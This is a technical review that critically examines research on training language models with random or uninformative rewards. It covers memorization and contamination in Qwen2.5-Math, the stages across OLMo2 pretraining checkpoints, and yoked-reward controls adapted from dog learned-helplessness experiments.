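The logit lens converts a layer's activation into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Yan and colleagues applied it to two attempts at a MATH-500 question, which asks for a + b if the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is a < x < b. The correct answer is 4. In the correct attempt, the MLP at layer 19 gave an early signal, and the MLP at layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In the attempt that ended in "3", the early signal was weaker, but MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4". Yan and colleagues interpret this as a stored answer that the model failed to retrieve.

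The written answers suggest a simpler explanation. In the successful attempt, the model had solved the inequality correctly and written that −1 + 5 = 4 before giving its final answer, so it did not need to recall the answer. In the failed attempt, it wrote a short program that added 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one. That program sets a to −1 and b to 4, and its correct output is 3. The number 4 was already in the text as the value of b, so a layer that promotes "4" may only be reflecting that.

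### Turning neurons up and down

Steering comes closest to a causal test of memory. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed direction, **w**ᵢ, and an activation, kᵢ, that sets how strongly the direction is added to the output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i k_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Yan and colleagues call kᵢ the neuron's key. They picked ten neurons in a layer and multiplied their keys by a factor α, from 0 (off) to 3. On the benchmarks they consider contaminated, turning the neurons down at layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4 points.

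This is hard to interpret because of how the experimenters chose the neurons. They scored a neuron higher if it was strongly active and if its direction favored the tokens of the correct answer. Turning up such neurons could raise accuracy even if the model had never seen the question. One example question asks for the sum of an infinite series, which is 2. With the neurons turned up, the model predicted partial sums that climbed past 2 to 2.519, then concluded that they approach 2. The answer seems to have overridden the calculation, but this may be because the experimenters used the answer to select the neurons.

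Steering had no systematic effect on leakage-free problems. This counts against the simpler explanation, under which neurons chosen in the same way should have helped there too. But the effects are small. In the full results for all 28 layers, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 points, as it would with 40 questions, and some layers outside 18 to 20 show swings as large as those at layer 18.

### Questions chosen by their outcome

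Several of these analyses compare questions that went from wrong to right with "stable" questions that the model got right both times. Yan and colleagues treat the first group as leaked, but going from wrong to right isn't evidence of a leak, because better reasoning or chance would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. If two identical models each have an even chance of solving a question, the first will fail and the second succeed a quarter of the time. Selecting only those cases would show accuracy rising from 0% to 100%, even though the models are identical.

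The untrained model could evidently answer most of the questions in the MATH-500 "leaked" group already. Yan and colleagues report that it gets 78% of them right, although they had defined the group by the model's wrong answers. Either its answers vary between attempts or the test conditions differed.

The way the questions were selected also accounts for part of the later contrast between the two groups. Stable questions are likely to be easier, so the model should keep answering them correctly when its network is disturbed, and the questions it only just gets right after training should be the first to fail. The same difference in difficulty could explain why a probe can tell the two groups apart, most accurately at layer 20, and why the paths of their activations separate around layers 18 to 20.

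LiveMathBench is a useful check because Yan and colleagues selected its questions in the same way. Accuracy on its wrong-to-right group stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset, and the stable group was more sensitive to the resets. Selection alone would not predict this reversal. But the wrong-to-right group is probably small, since the trained model solved only 21 of the benchmark's 100 problems in their final test.

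In that test, they turned down 50 neurons only when a probe at layer 19 detected likely memorization. The probe detected it on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and the model then lost 19 of its correct answers. The probe never detected likely memorization on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so they turned down no neurons there and the scores could not change. The probe clearly distinguishes most of these MATH-500 questions from newer problems, which could be because the model remembers them or because they differ in style and difficulty.

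MinervaMath is the hardest benchmark to reconcile with the memorization account. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated, and resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy more there than on MATH-500. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems, hardly more than on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues find that, after training, the model is better at completing the MinervaMath questions it used to answer wrongly and now answers correctly. If the benchmark is almost uncontaminated, though, these layers matter for gains that have little to do with memorized questions.

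A better experiment would sort the questions before training by whether the model can complete them from their openings, and match the two groups for difficulty. Shao and colleagues trained this model with both correct and random rewards, so researchers could run the same patching, reset and steering tests on both. If the effect is specific to recall under uninformative rewards, it should appear for memorized questions in the random-reward model and be much weaker in the correct-reward model.

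## Random rewards at successive stages of OLMo's pretraining

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so nobody can check what the model had seen before random rewards raised its scores. OLMo2-7B is easier to study because its developers released both its training data and copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues gave 37 of these copies the same random-reward training to see when during pretraining the model begins to benefit from it.

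The first 25 checkpoints come from the main pretraining stage, which covered 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other 12 come from mid-training, which added 50 billion tokens of more selective data. Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint four times with ground-truth rewards and eight times with random rewards. They generated arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing, so the model is unlikely to have seen the test problems.

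These were small training runs. In each of 500 updates, the model generated four rollouts for one question, so a whole run used 2,000 rollouts, about as many as Shao and colleagues used in two rounds. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, not the original weights.

### Three stages

| Checkpoint (tokens) | Starting accuracy | Mean after correct rewards | Mean after random rewards | Range after random rewards |
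|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% | 3.0% | 1.5–4.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 2.0–13.0% |
| Mid-training, +5 billion | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 2.5–77.5% |
| Mid-training, +13 billion | 19.0% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 0–20.0% |
| Mid-training, +21 billion | 26.0% | 99.5% | 39.3% | 3.0–89.5% |

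Mao and colleagues call the early model "dormant" because neither correct nor random rewards help it. After 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards added 0.5. By the end of pretraining they call the model "receptive", as correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training they call it "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%.

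The starting score poorly predicts what training will achieve. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but correct rewards helped the later one far more. With four runs each, though, even a perfectly consistent difference would have a p-value of at least 0.125.

Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar order, with worked answers beginning to help at earlier checkpoints than worked answers with the numbers masked. This comparison involves no clipping or reward groups, but it is rough, because Mao and colleagues recovered the scores from an old figure and don't have the results for individual seeds.

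The random-reward runs are a flawed control because they differ from the correct-reward runs in more than their rewards. Their loss includes an extra term with a coefficient of 0.01, which is set to zero in the correct-reward runs. The term resembles a KL penalty, but its gradient lowers the probability of the tokens the model has just sampled, regardless of the reference model. This effect may not average out, because the model sampled only from the most probable 95% of its distribution.

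### A wider spread, but hardly a higher average

The large gain at the start of mid-training didn't last. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

These 96 runs gained about 3.7 points on average, slightly less than at the end of pretraining, though 56 ended below their starting score and 39 above it. Mao and colleagues report that final scores under random rewards averaged 17.3 points higher in mid-training than in pretraining, but the starting scores already differed by about 15 points.

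The spread of results clearly changed. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or above, while 15 of the 96 from mid-training did. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at a scheduled test but ended below it. This looks more like a random walk than a steady drift toward better answers.

Random rewards can also undo gains from correct rewards. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the first mid-training checkpoint with correct rewards for 50 steps, then with random rewards for the next 450. One of the five runs fell from 90.5% after 100 steps to 3.0% at the end, and another fell from 78.5% to 1.0%. The other three kept large gains.

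### New data and an unreliable starting score

The training data and the learning-rate schedule both changed at the start of mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in the mid-training mixture. The mixture also contains synthetic mathematics, including TinyGSM-MIND. Mao and colleagues modeled their test problems on GSM8K and acknowledge that the checkpoints differ in exposure to the task. The new response to random rewards may therefore come from practice on similar problems.

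The length of the dormant stage also depends on the data. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on a version of the same mixture, about 20% of it mathematics. After only four billion tokens, reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised its GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. That result excludes runs that failed to improve, as some seeds did at early checkpoints. They also continued their runs until the scores leveled off, whereas Mao and colleagues always stopped at 500 updates. On harder problems, adding ten billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did.

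Some evidence from outside OLMo suggests that models respond little to reinforcement learning early in pretraining. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found limited gains when reinforcement learning started from weakly pretrained models. Neither this study nor the one by Bansal and colleagues tested random rewards.

The scores also depend on how Mao and colleagues extract the answers. Their main scorer looks for a number after the requested marker, then for an equation or an answer phrase, and finally takes the last number in the response. Some untrained checkpoints answer the question and then write another one, so the scorer may pick up a number from the wrong problem. When Mao and colleagues cut each response off at the next "Question:", the starting score for the checkpoint from the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%.

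The model could evidently already solve many of the problems. If the cutoff left the trained models' scores unchanged, correct rewards would have added about 40 points there, half the reported gain. Mao and colleagues haven't validated the cutoff as a scoring rule, and they can't apply it to every run because they no longer have all the complete outputs.

The first mid-training checkpoint is less affected. Its starting score rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so running on into a new question doesn't explain why it started low. Its successful runs didn't simply learn the requested format either. Under a strict scorer that requires the answer on its own marked line, all 15 high-scoring random-reward runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. In one typical response from a related run, the model correctly calculates that a customer gets $60 in change but never writes the marker.

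### A reward with no information about correctness

A coin toss can't tell a model which answers are right, and Mao and colleagues make this precise. Let R be the reward at step t, C whether the sampled answer is correct, X the question and H the training history so far. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

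They also prove the stronger result that the program for checking answers has no effect at any point in the run. Suppose two runs use different checkers but start from the same weights and use the same questions, sampling randomness and coin tosses. Both models write the same first answer, receive the same reward and get the same update. They therefore start the second step with identical weights, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Replacing the correct checker with one that accepts only wrong answers would change nothing, because training never uses the checker.

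The proof doesn't rule out the question itself as a source of information. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so the difficulty lies in computing it, and training might make that computation more reliable even if the reward contributes nothing. The model also trains on its own answers and could acquire a new ability as it does so. The proof therefore doesn't show that the complete skill was present at the start.

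Nor does an average of zero make the updates the same for every model. For a group of G rollouts sampled from the model's own distribution, Mao and colleagues show that the gradient ĝ before clipping satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{a_G}{G}\,F$$

where a_G is the average squared advantage and F is the Fisher information matrix. F describes which small weight changes would most alter the probabilities of the model's answers, so the random updates are largest in those directions. Both the model and the prompt affect F.

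The updates can also change behavior on average. For a smooth measure f of the model's behavior and a small learning rate η, the expected change after one update is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\;\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)\big)$$

The average rises if f curves upward in the directions the updates tend to take and falls if f curves downward, which could explain why random rewards help one checkpoint and harm another. The formula is only a rough guide, because accuracy isn't a smooth function of the weights and the optimizer transforms each gradient before updating the weights.

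### The same answers and the same coin tosses

To test whether the model itself matters, Mao and colleagues had the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each generate a set of answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both stored sets, using identical random rewards, with 16 repetitions.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Mean gain, main scorer | Best final score | Mean gain with the cutoff |
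|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | +0.6 | 9.5% | −12.7 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | +4.5 | 80.0% | +23.9 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | +2.9 | 14.0% | −20.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | +13.7 | 57.0% | +24.8 |

Chen and colleagues attributed the gains to the quality of a model's own rollouts, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. That can't explain the differences here, because the same wrong answers received the same rewards in both checkpoints' training. The quality of the rollouts may still matter, since the mid-training checkpoint gained more from its own answers than from the older model's.

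The cutoff makes the result harder to explain by starting strength. With the cutoff applied, the pretraining checkpoint started as the better model, at 41.5% against 14.5%, but it got worse while the other improved. However, this training used stored answers, and Chen and colleagues' theory is about models that keep generating new ones.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Mao and colleagues planned six tests in advance, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both models trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The tests for larger gains did not reach significance.

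The experiment's loss had no clipping, yet the mid-training checkpoint still improved on average. Clipping was also rare in the main runs, because each group of rollouts received only one update. Token probabilities left the clipping range in 519 of 318,000 steps across all the tasks. In a separate set of 15 runs with groups of four, token probabilities never left the range, yet five runs gained more than 10 points. Occasional large gains therefore don't require clipping, though it could still contribute to the more consistent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

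### Training on prompts without a problem

To test what the prompts contribute, Mao and colleagues returned to the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before training, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four kept the usual template, which asks the model to solve the mathematics problem, show its reasoning and mark the final answer. These four contained real problems, the same problems with the words shuffled, unrelated exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or random tokens. The fifth was random tokens with no template. The test always used real problems.

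| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Shuffled problems | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

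Real mathematics problems gave the lowest average, and the best single run had trained on unrelated exam questions. The model evidently doesn't need problems to practice on. With random tokens inside the template, half the runs gained or lost more than 10 points, while none did without the template. That difference is highly significant, but the difference in large gains alone, four runs against none, is not statistically significant.

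The template therefore seems to determine whether random updates have any effect, good or bad, on the model's performance in mathematics. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Mao and colleagues also excluded digits and task-related words such as "solve" from the random tokens in the prompts without a template.

They repeated this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight runs for each kind of prompt. Qwen started at about 44%. Its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the template and from 43% to 51% without it. Llama started at 25.5%. One run with the template reached 64%, but three collapsed, and Llama's average score fell with or without the template.

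The appendix contains the study's only direct measurement of internal change. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix, and one of the two starts at zero. After training on random tokens alone, the matrices that started at zero had an average norm of 2.298, compared with 2.099 when the template was included. By this measure, the model changed slightly more without the template, even though scores changed by only 1.1 points on average, compared with 12.6 points with it.

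A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a control run left the model's internals unchanged. These norms cover only one of the two matrices and don't show the direction of change, so the effective weight changes may differ in size. Training without the template may also have mainly changed how the model responds to strings of random tokens, which the test didn't include.

The choice of prompts also matters when the text is meaningful. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) drew random rewards evenly between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 mathematics prompts. After training on 10,000 general chat prompts instead, it improved only minimally on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

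The same narrow training, with 100 mathematics prompts, cut a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's GSM8K accuracy from 86% to about 32%, but lowered its general knowledge and instruction-following scores by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the prompts determines how widely random rewards affect a model. But their narrow sets also repeated each prompt far more often, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition.

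### Reachability and the best run

Mao and colleagues use these experiments to measure what they call reachability, the best average performance that training could achieve from a given starting point under stated limits. For a checkpoint θ₀ and a training budget B, they define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here J is the score on the task, 𝒜 ranges over the permitted training methods, and the average is over random seeds. The random-reward probe permits only methods that never use the correct answers. Random-reward training is one such method, so its mean gain is a lower bound on the reachable improvement.

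The definition uses the mean, but the study's main graphs show the best run at each checkpoint, which favors random rewards because they have eight runs against four. Choosing the best run also reintroduces information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N trained models adds at most log₂ N bits of information about correctness, which is three bits for eight runs. That was enough at the first mid-training checkpoint to select a model scoring 77.5% from a group that also included one scoring 2.5%.

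Even the mean isn't entirely free of such selection. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate and the coefficient of the extra loss term after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs scored against correct answers. The theorem covers training with fixed settings, so it doesn't account for information used to choose them.

They also say the three stages follow from a proof that correct rewards help at least as much as random ones, but the inequality they prove only compares random rewards with other methods that don't use correct answers. The evidence that correct rewards usually do better is experimental, but random rewards were marginally ahead at 34 billion tokens.

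### Code, lookup and two other models

The stages occur at different times for different tasks. Mao and colleagues tested 12 of the OLMo2-7B checkpoints on short Python programs and on a lookup task. The lookup questions are about invented people (for example, "Where does this person's teacher live?"), and the prompt contains all the facts needed to answer them.

On code, runs with correct rewards scored almost nothing before mid-training, except for one that reached 11.0%. At mid-training, all 16 ended between 16.5% and 27.0%. Most runs with random rewards ended at or near zero, but an occasional one succeeded, and the best scored 19.0%. The prompts include one of the tests that the program must pass, so even with random rewards the model got some information about the task.

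The model became receptive much earlier on lookup than on arithmetic. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised lookup accuracy from 3.0% to about 97% but barely helped with arithmetic. In mid-training, random rewards lowered the mean lookup score at all four checkpoints, by between 7 and 37 points, and 27 of the 32 runs ended lower than they started. Mao and colleagues present the best scores, which were around 80% at three of the four checkpoints, as the same developmental pattern as on arithmetic, but the averages contradict this. The study's own definition of autodidactic requires a positive mean gain, so the model never became autodidactic on lookup.

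SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model from another developer, reached only the receptive stage. At the last of four checkpoints, after 10.75 trillion tokens, two runs with correct rewards ended at 54% and 78%, while all eight with random rewards stayed below 8%.

OLMo-3-7B responded to random rewards at a later stage of training than OLMo2-7B did. Early in mid-training, random rewards lowered its mean score from 18.0% to 14.1%. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training, they raised it from 30.0% to 47.7%, and four of the eight runs gained more than 10 points. But Clay and colleagues, citing the developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025), state that the base model's scores don't improve under random rewards. The difference could come from the checkpoint, the benchmarks, the use of LoRA or the lenient scoring, and no experiment has yet separated these.

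The results for OLMo2-7B are easier to reconcile. Shao and colleagues found that the released model stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards, and Yan and colleagues found that its accuracy remained low after training on wrong answers. The last mid-training checkpoint, probably the closest to the released model, lost an average of 6.6 points over 32 random-reward runs on real problems. Three of those runs gained more than 10 points, which a study with only one or two seeds could easily miss.

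## Giving a twin model the same rewards regardless of its answers

Rewarding a model by coin toss makes its rewards independent of whether its answers are correct, but it also changes how many rewards the model gets and when. A model rewarded for correct answers gets more rewards as it improves, while a fair coin rewards about half the answers throughout. A yoked control avoids this mismatch by giving a twin model the first model's rewards in the same order, regardless of the twin's answers. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used this design to test whether a model learns a new task faster if its earlier rewards depended on its own answers.

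### From dogs to model copies

The design comes from animal psychology. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave eight dogs 64 electric shocks each, which the dogs could end by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight yoked dogs received shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. Another eight received no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the yoked dogs failed at least nine times, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of the dogs that had been able to end their shocks.

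Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, an idea that became known as learned helplessness. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, later gave an exact definition of what these dogs lacked. An animal has control over an outcome if, for some response R,

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid R) \neq P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no } R)$$

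For a yoked dog, the two probabilities are equal for every response.

In the 1960s the psychologist Russell Church pointed out a flaw in yoked designs. The two animals in a pair differ, and the timing of the outcomes suits only one of them. Suppose half of all dogs can tolerate a shock for two seconds and the other half for ten, and that each dog with a working panel presses it on reaching its limit. These dogs never get a shock longer than they can tolerate. But a quarter of the yoked dogs can tolerate only two seconds and have a partner that waits ten, so they get eight seconds too many. The yoked group would then do worse even if control had no effect, and testing more pairs wouldn't help, because the proportion would still be a quarter.

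Maier and Seligman replied in a footnote that the criticism doesn't apply to helplessness experiments, because the yoked animals are the experimental group and the others are the controls. But the mismatch exists whichever group counts as the control. In the 1967 experiment, Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel, and acknowledged that this might bias the result.

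Two copies of a language model start with identical weights, so neither is naturally more sensitive than the other. After that, only the experimental treatment and the random draws of answers and rewards can make them differ, and the draws don't systematically favor either copy.

### A game with two buttons

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, and trained only the MLP blocks in the last four layers. The model played a text game in which it chose A or B twice. Before the experiment, Schulz had taught it to answer B then A in this game, and A then B in a second game.

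The copies then trained in pairs for 64 updates, playing the first game eight times per update. One copy in each pair, which Schulz calls contingent, received a reward with 90% probability after answering B then A, and with 10% probability after any other answer. Its yoked twin received the same rewards, play by play. Each copy also lost 0.2 whenever it opened with B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. Every update included the same supervised practice on the second game.

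Schulz then trained each copy on a version of the game with new answer tokens, X and Y, and measured its expected reward minus its expected cost after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates. A copy's gain is its average over the last six measurements minus its starting value. Each copy learned all four possible answer sequences in separate runs.

On average, the contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is 0.01 of reward. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so the contingent copies learned faster but didn't end up better.

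The largest advantage, 5.39 points, was unsurprisingly on the sequence that the contingent copies had already practiced. The two sequences that repeat one answer are more informative because neither had been the rewarded sequence before. The contingent copies started behind on both, by 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points in the probability of the correct sequence. Four updates later, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 percentage points.

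The overall result held up on other starting models. Schulz trained eight more from Qwen3-0.6B, ran three pairs from each, and found an average advantage of 3.02 points (2.47 to 3.57), positive for all eight. Four starting models made from Qwen3-1.7B, about three times as large, gave 3.90 points (2.29 to 5.51), again positive for all four.

The reversed sequence, equivalent to A then B, is the exception. In the original eight pairs, the advantage was at least 3.27 points on every sequence. On the eight new starting models, it was only 0.61 points for the reversed sequence, with an interval that includes zero. All the copies had kept practicing that sequence in the second game, so they had less left to learn.

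### The same rewards produced different answers

Yoking matched the rewards but not the behavior, so the twins had practiced different answers by the time of the test. The contingent copies answered B then A in 4,039 of their 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies mostly answered A then A (2,369 plays), which avoids the cost.

The same rewards also produced different amounts of training. Schulz's update compares each play's reward, after costs, with the average of the other seven, so the eight differences add up to zero. If all eight answers are the same, these differences raise and lower the probability of that answer by equal amounts and cancel out. The contingent copies gave some other answer in only 57 plays, so the rewards had no effect in at least 455 of their 512 updates. The yoked copies gave more varied answers, so their rewards almost certainly affected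 many more updates.

Schulz used two further groups of copies to find the source of the advantage. One of them, the reference copies, did the supervised practice on the second game but learned nothing from rewards. This third group is needed because a gap between twins could mean that having control helped one or that lacking it harmed the other. Psychologists have revised their own answer to this question in animals. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that passivity now appears to be the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

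| Comparison on the eight new starting models | Difference in gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 3.24 points | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 points | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 points | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so most of the gap between the yoked and contingent copies is a benefit to the contingent copies. But the yoked copies had also learned to avoid the penalty, and if that helped them later, it could hide some harm caused by the uninformative rewards.

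The dogs showed the opposite pattern. Those with control did no better than unshocked dogs, and the yoked ones did much worse. Schulz calls it an open question whether control can also make animals learn faster than untrained ones. *Metaplasticity and behavior* offers some evidence that it can. Rats with severed spinal cords learned a leg response faster than unshocked rats if they had previously controlled their shocks, while yoked rats failed to learn it.

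The other group was used to test the effect of practice. Each copy in it trained by supervised learning on the answers a contingent copy had given, in the same order but without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, or 88% of the contingent copies' 3.81-point advantage. Most of the benefit could therefore come from repeating one answer, and the rewards may matter mainly because they led the model to repeat it.

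### Fixing the answers in advance

Schulz's second experiment removed the difference in practice between the two copies by using answers that were all written beforehand. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, and no answer carried a penalty. In every update, two of the eight answers were B then A, and exactly two answers earned a reward. The contingent copy was always rewarded for the two B-then-A answers, while its twin was rewarded for two of the eight chosen at random.

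This time the later task was less similar to the game. The copies had to learn a sequence of three answers, each with three options, in a new format and by supervised training. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies' probability of giving the whole sequence correctly rose 8.67 points more than their twins' (7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. The 8.67 isn't comparable with the earlier 4.02, which measures a different quantity over a longer period.

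So rewards can affect later learning even when two models train on identical text. This is the paper's strongest result, and it matters for any control that matches only the training data. But the contingent copies started the new task 2.92 points ahead, and Schulz acknowledges that a higher start can affect how fast a probability rises, even though the gain subtracts the starting value. The comparison also had no reference group, so the difference could reflect a benefit to one twin or harm to the other.

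It's also unclear exactly what the rewards contributed. In each update, for both twins, a rewarded answer scores 6/7 above the average of the other seven, and an unrewarded one scores 2/7 below it. But the contingent copy gets the same push toward B then A every time, while its twin's two rewards both go to B-then-A answers in only one update in 28, and neither reward does in 15 of 28. The twin's updates therefore tend to cancel each other out. If every push were the same size, 64 pushes in one direction would move a model eight times as far as 64 in random directions.

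Any consistent push in one direction could then explain the faster learning, even without rewards. Schulz raises this possibility and leaves it open. The copies that learned from replayed answers make it more plausible, because they had a consistent target and no rewards, yet gained nearly as much as the contingent copies.

### Forecasting the faster learner from its weights

To attribute the later difference to the weights, Schulz had to rule out other ways the earlier training could affect the test. Schulz cleared the prompt to remove any record of earlier plays, and reset the optimizer, Adam. Adam uses running averages of past gradients to set the size and direction of each update, so without the reset, twins with identical weights could still learn at different speeds.

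The scale of the weights can also affect learning speed without affecting the answers. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6, but a small change to the first weight has twice the effect in the second case. Each hidden unit in Qwen's MLP blocks has a vector of incoming weights, **u**, and a vector of outgoing weights, **d**. Schulz rescaled them before the test:

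$$\mathbf{u} \rightarrow \frac{\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{d} \rightarrow \lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\mathbf{d}$$

The two changes cancel, so the model's answers stay the same, but every unit's incoming weights now have length 1 in both twins. This removes one trivial explanation for different learning speeds, though the twins can still be at different distances from their starting weights.

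Schulz then built a simplified linear version of each copy. For small changes, a network's outputs respond to its weights almost in proportion:

$$f(\theta + \Delta) \approx f(\theta) + J\Delta$$

Here f(θ) is the copy's current output, Δ is a small change to the weights, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each weight affects each output. With f(θ) and J, Schulz could simulate all 32 updates of the new task without training the copy.

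The forecasts for the first experiment, saved before the real test, accurately predicted the advantages on the four sequences: the predictions were 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. Schulz then recalculated the forecasts using the Jacobian of the twins' shared starting model for both twins, but kept each twin's own starting answers. The predicted advantage almost disappeared, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. When Schulz swapped the twins' Jacobians, the predicted advantage reversed.

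The contingent copies therefore had an advantage in how their answers responded to further training, not in the answers they already gave. An ordinary evaluation would miss this difference, and on the repeated-answer sequences it would have ranked the slower learner first. Few other studies of control runs connect a measured internal difference so directly to later behavior.

However, the Jacobian doesn't show which features or circuits changed, or how the rewards changed them. The forecasts also come only from the first experiment, in which the twins had practiced different answers, so they show that the internal difference matters for learning, but not that it came from the rewards rather than the practice.

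### What yoking matches that a coin toss doesn't

In Schulz's game, the contingent copies must have earned rewards in about 89% of plays, given how they answered. Assigning rewards by independent coin tosses, as Mao and colleagues did, would have lowered that rate to 50%.

In GRPO, a coin-toss model would also update on many more questions than the target run, because its rewards are rarely identical across a whole group. Any extra change inside it could come from those additional updates alone. With yoked rewards, both models have the same number of groups without an update, at the same points in training.

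Another possible control is to shuffle the checker's rewards within each group, but how often the control model is rewarded then depends on its own accuracy. If it gets worse, it receives fewer rewards while the target run receives more.

| | Fair coin tosses | Shuffled within groups | Yoked rewards | Fixed answers, reassigned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rewards | about half the answers | depends on the control model | same as target run | same as target run |
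| Changes over time | none on average | follow the control model | same as target run | same as target run |
| Answers trained on | its own | its own | its own | same as target run |

Yoking in RLVR would require both models to see the same questions in the same order, because rewards earned on easy questions would otherwise go to hard ones. The models would also need different random numbers for sampling their answers. Since they start out identical, the same random numbers would give them the same first answers, and the yoked model's first rewards would match whether its own answers were correct. With separate draws, the rewards still reflect how hard each question is for the target model but don't favor the yoked model's correct answers over its wrong ones.

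Matching the answers as well, as in Schulz's second experiment, has the drawback that training on stored answers can work differently from ordinary RLVR, even when the rewards are correct. In ordinary RLVR, a model learns from what it has just written. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of game-playing agents on identical data. One agent generated the data by playing, and the other, the passive agent, only learned from it. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for its partner. In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a well-trained agent and learned from games played by that agent, which was no longer being trained. The copy still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games.

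Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong estimates of how good rarely tried actions are. GRPO makes no such estimates, so language models trained with it may suffer less. But an RLVR experiment that uses stored answers should still train both models on them. If only the control trained on them, the comparison would mix the effect of the rewards with the effect of learning from another model's text.

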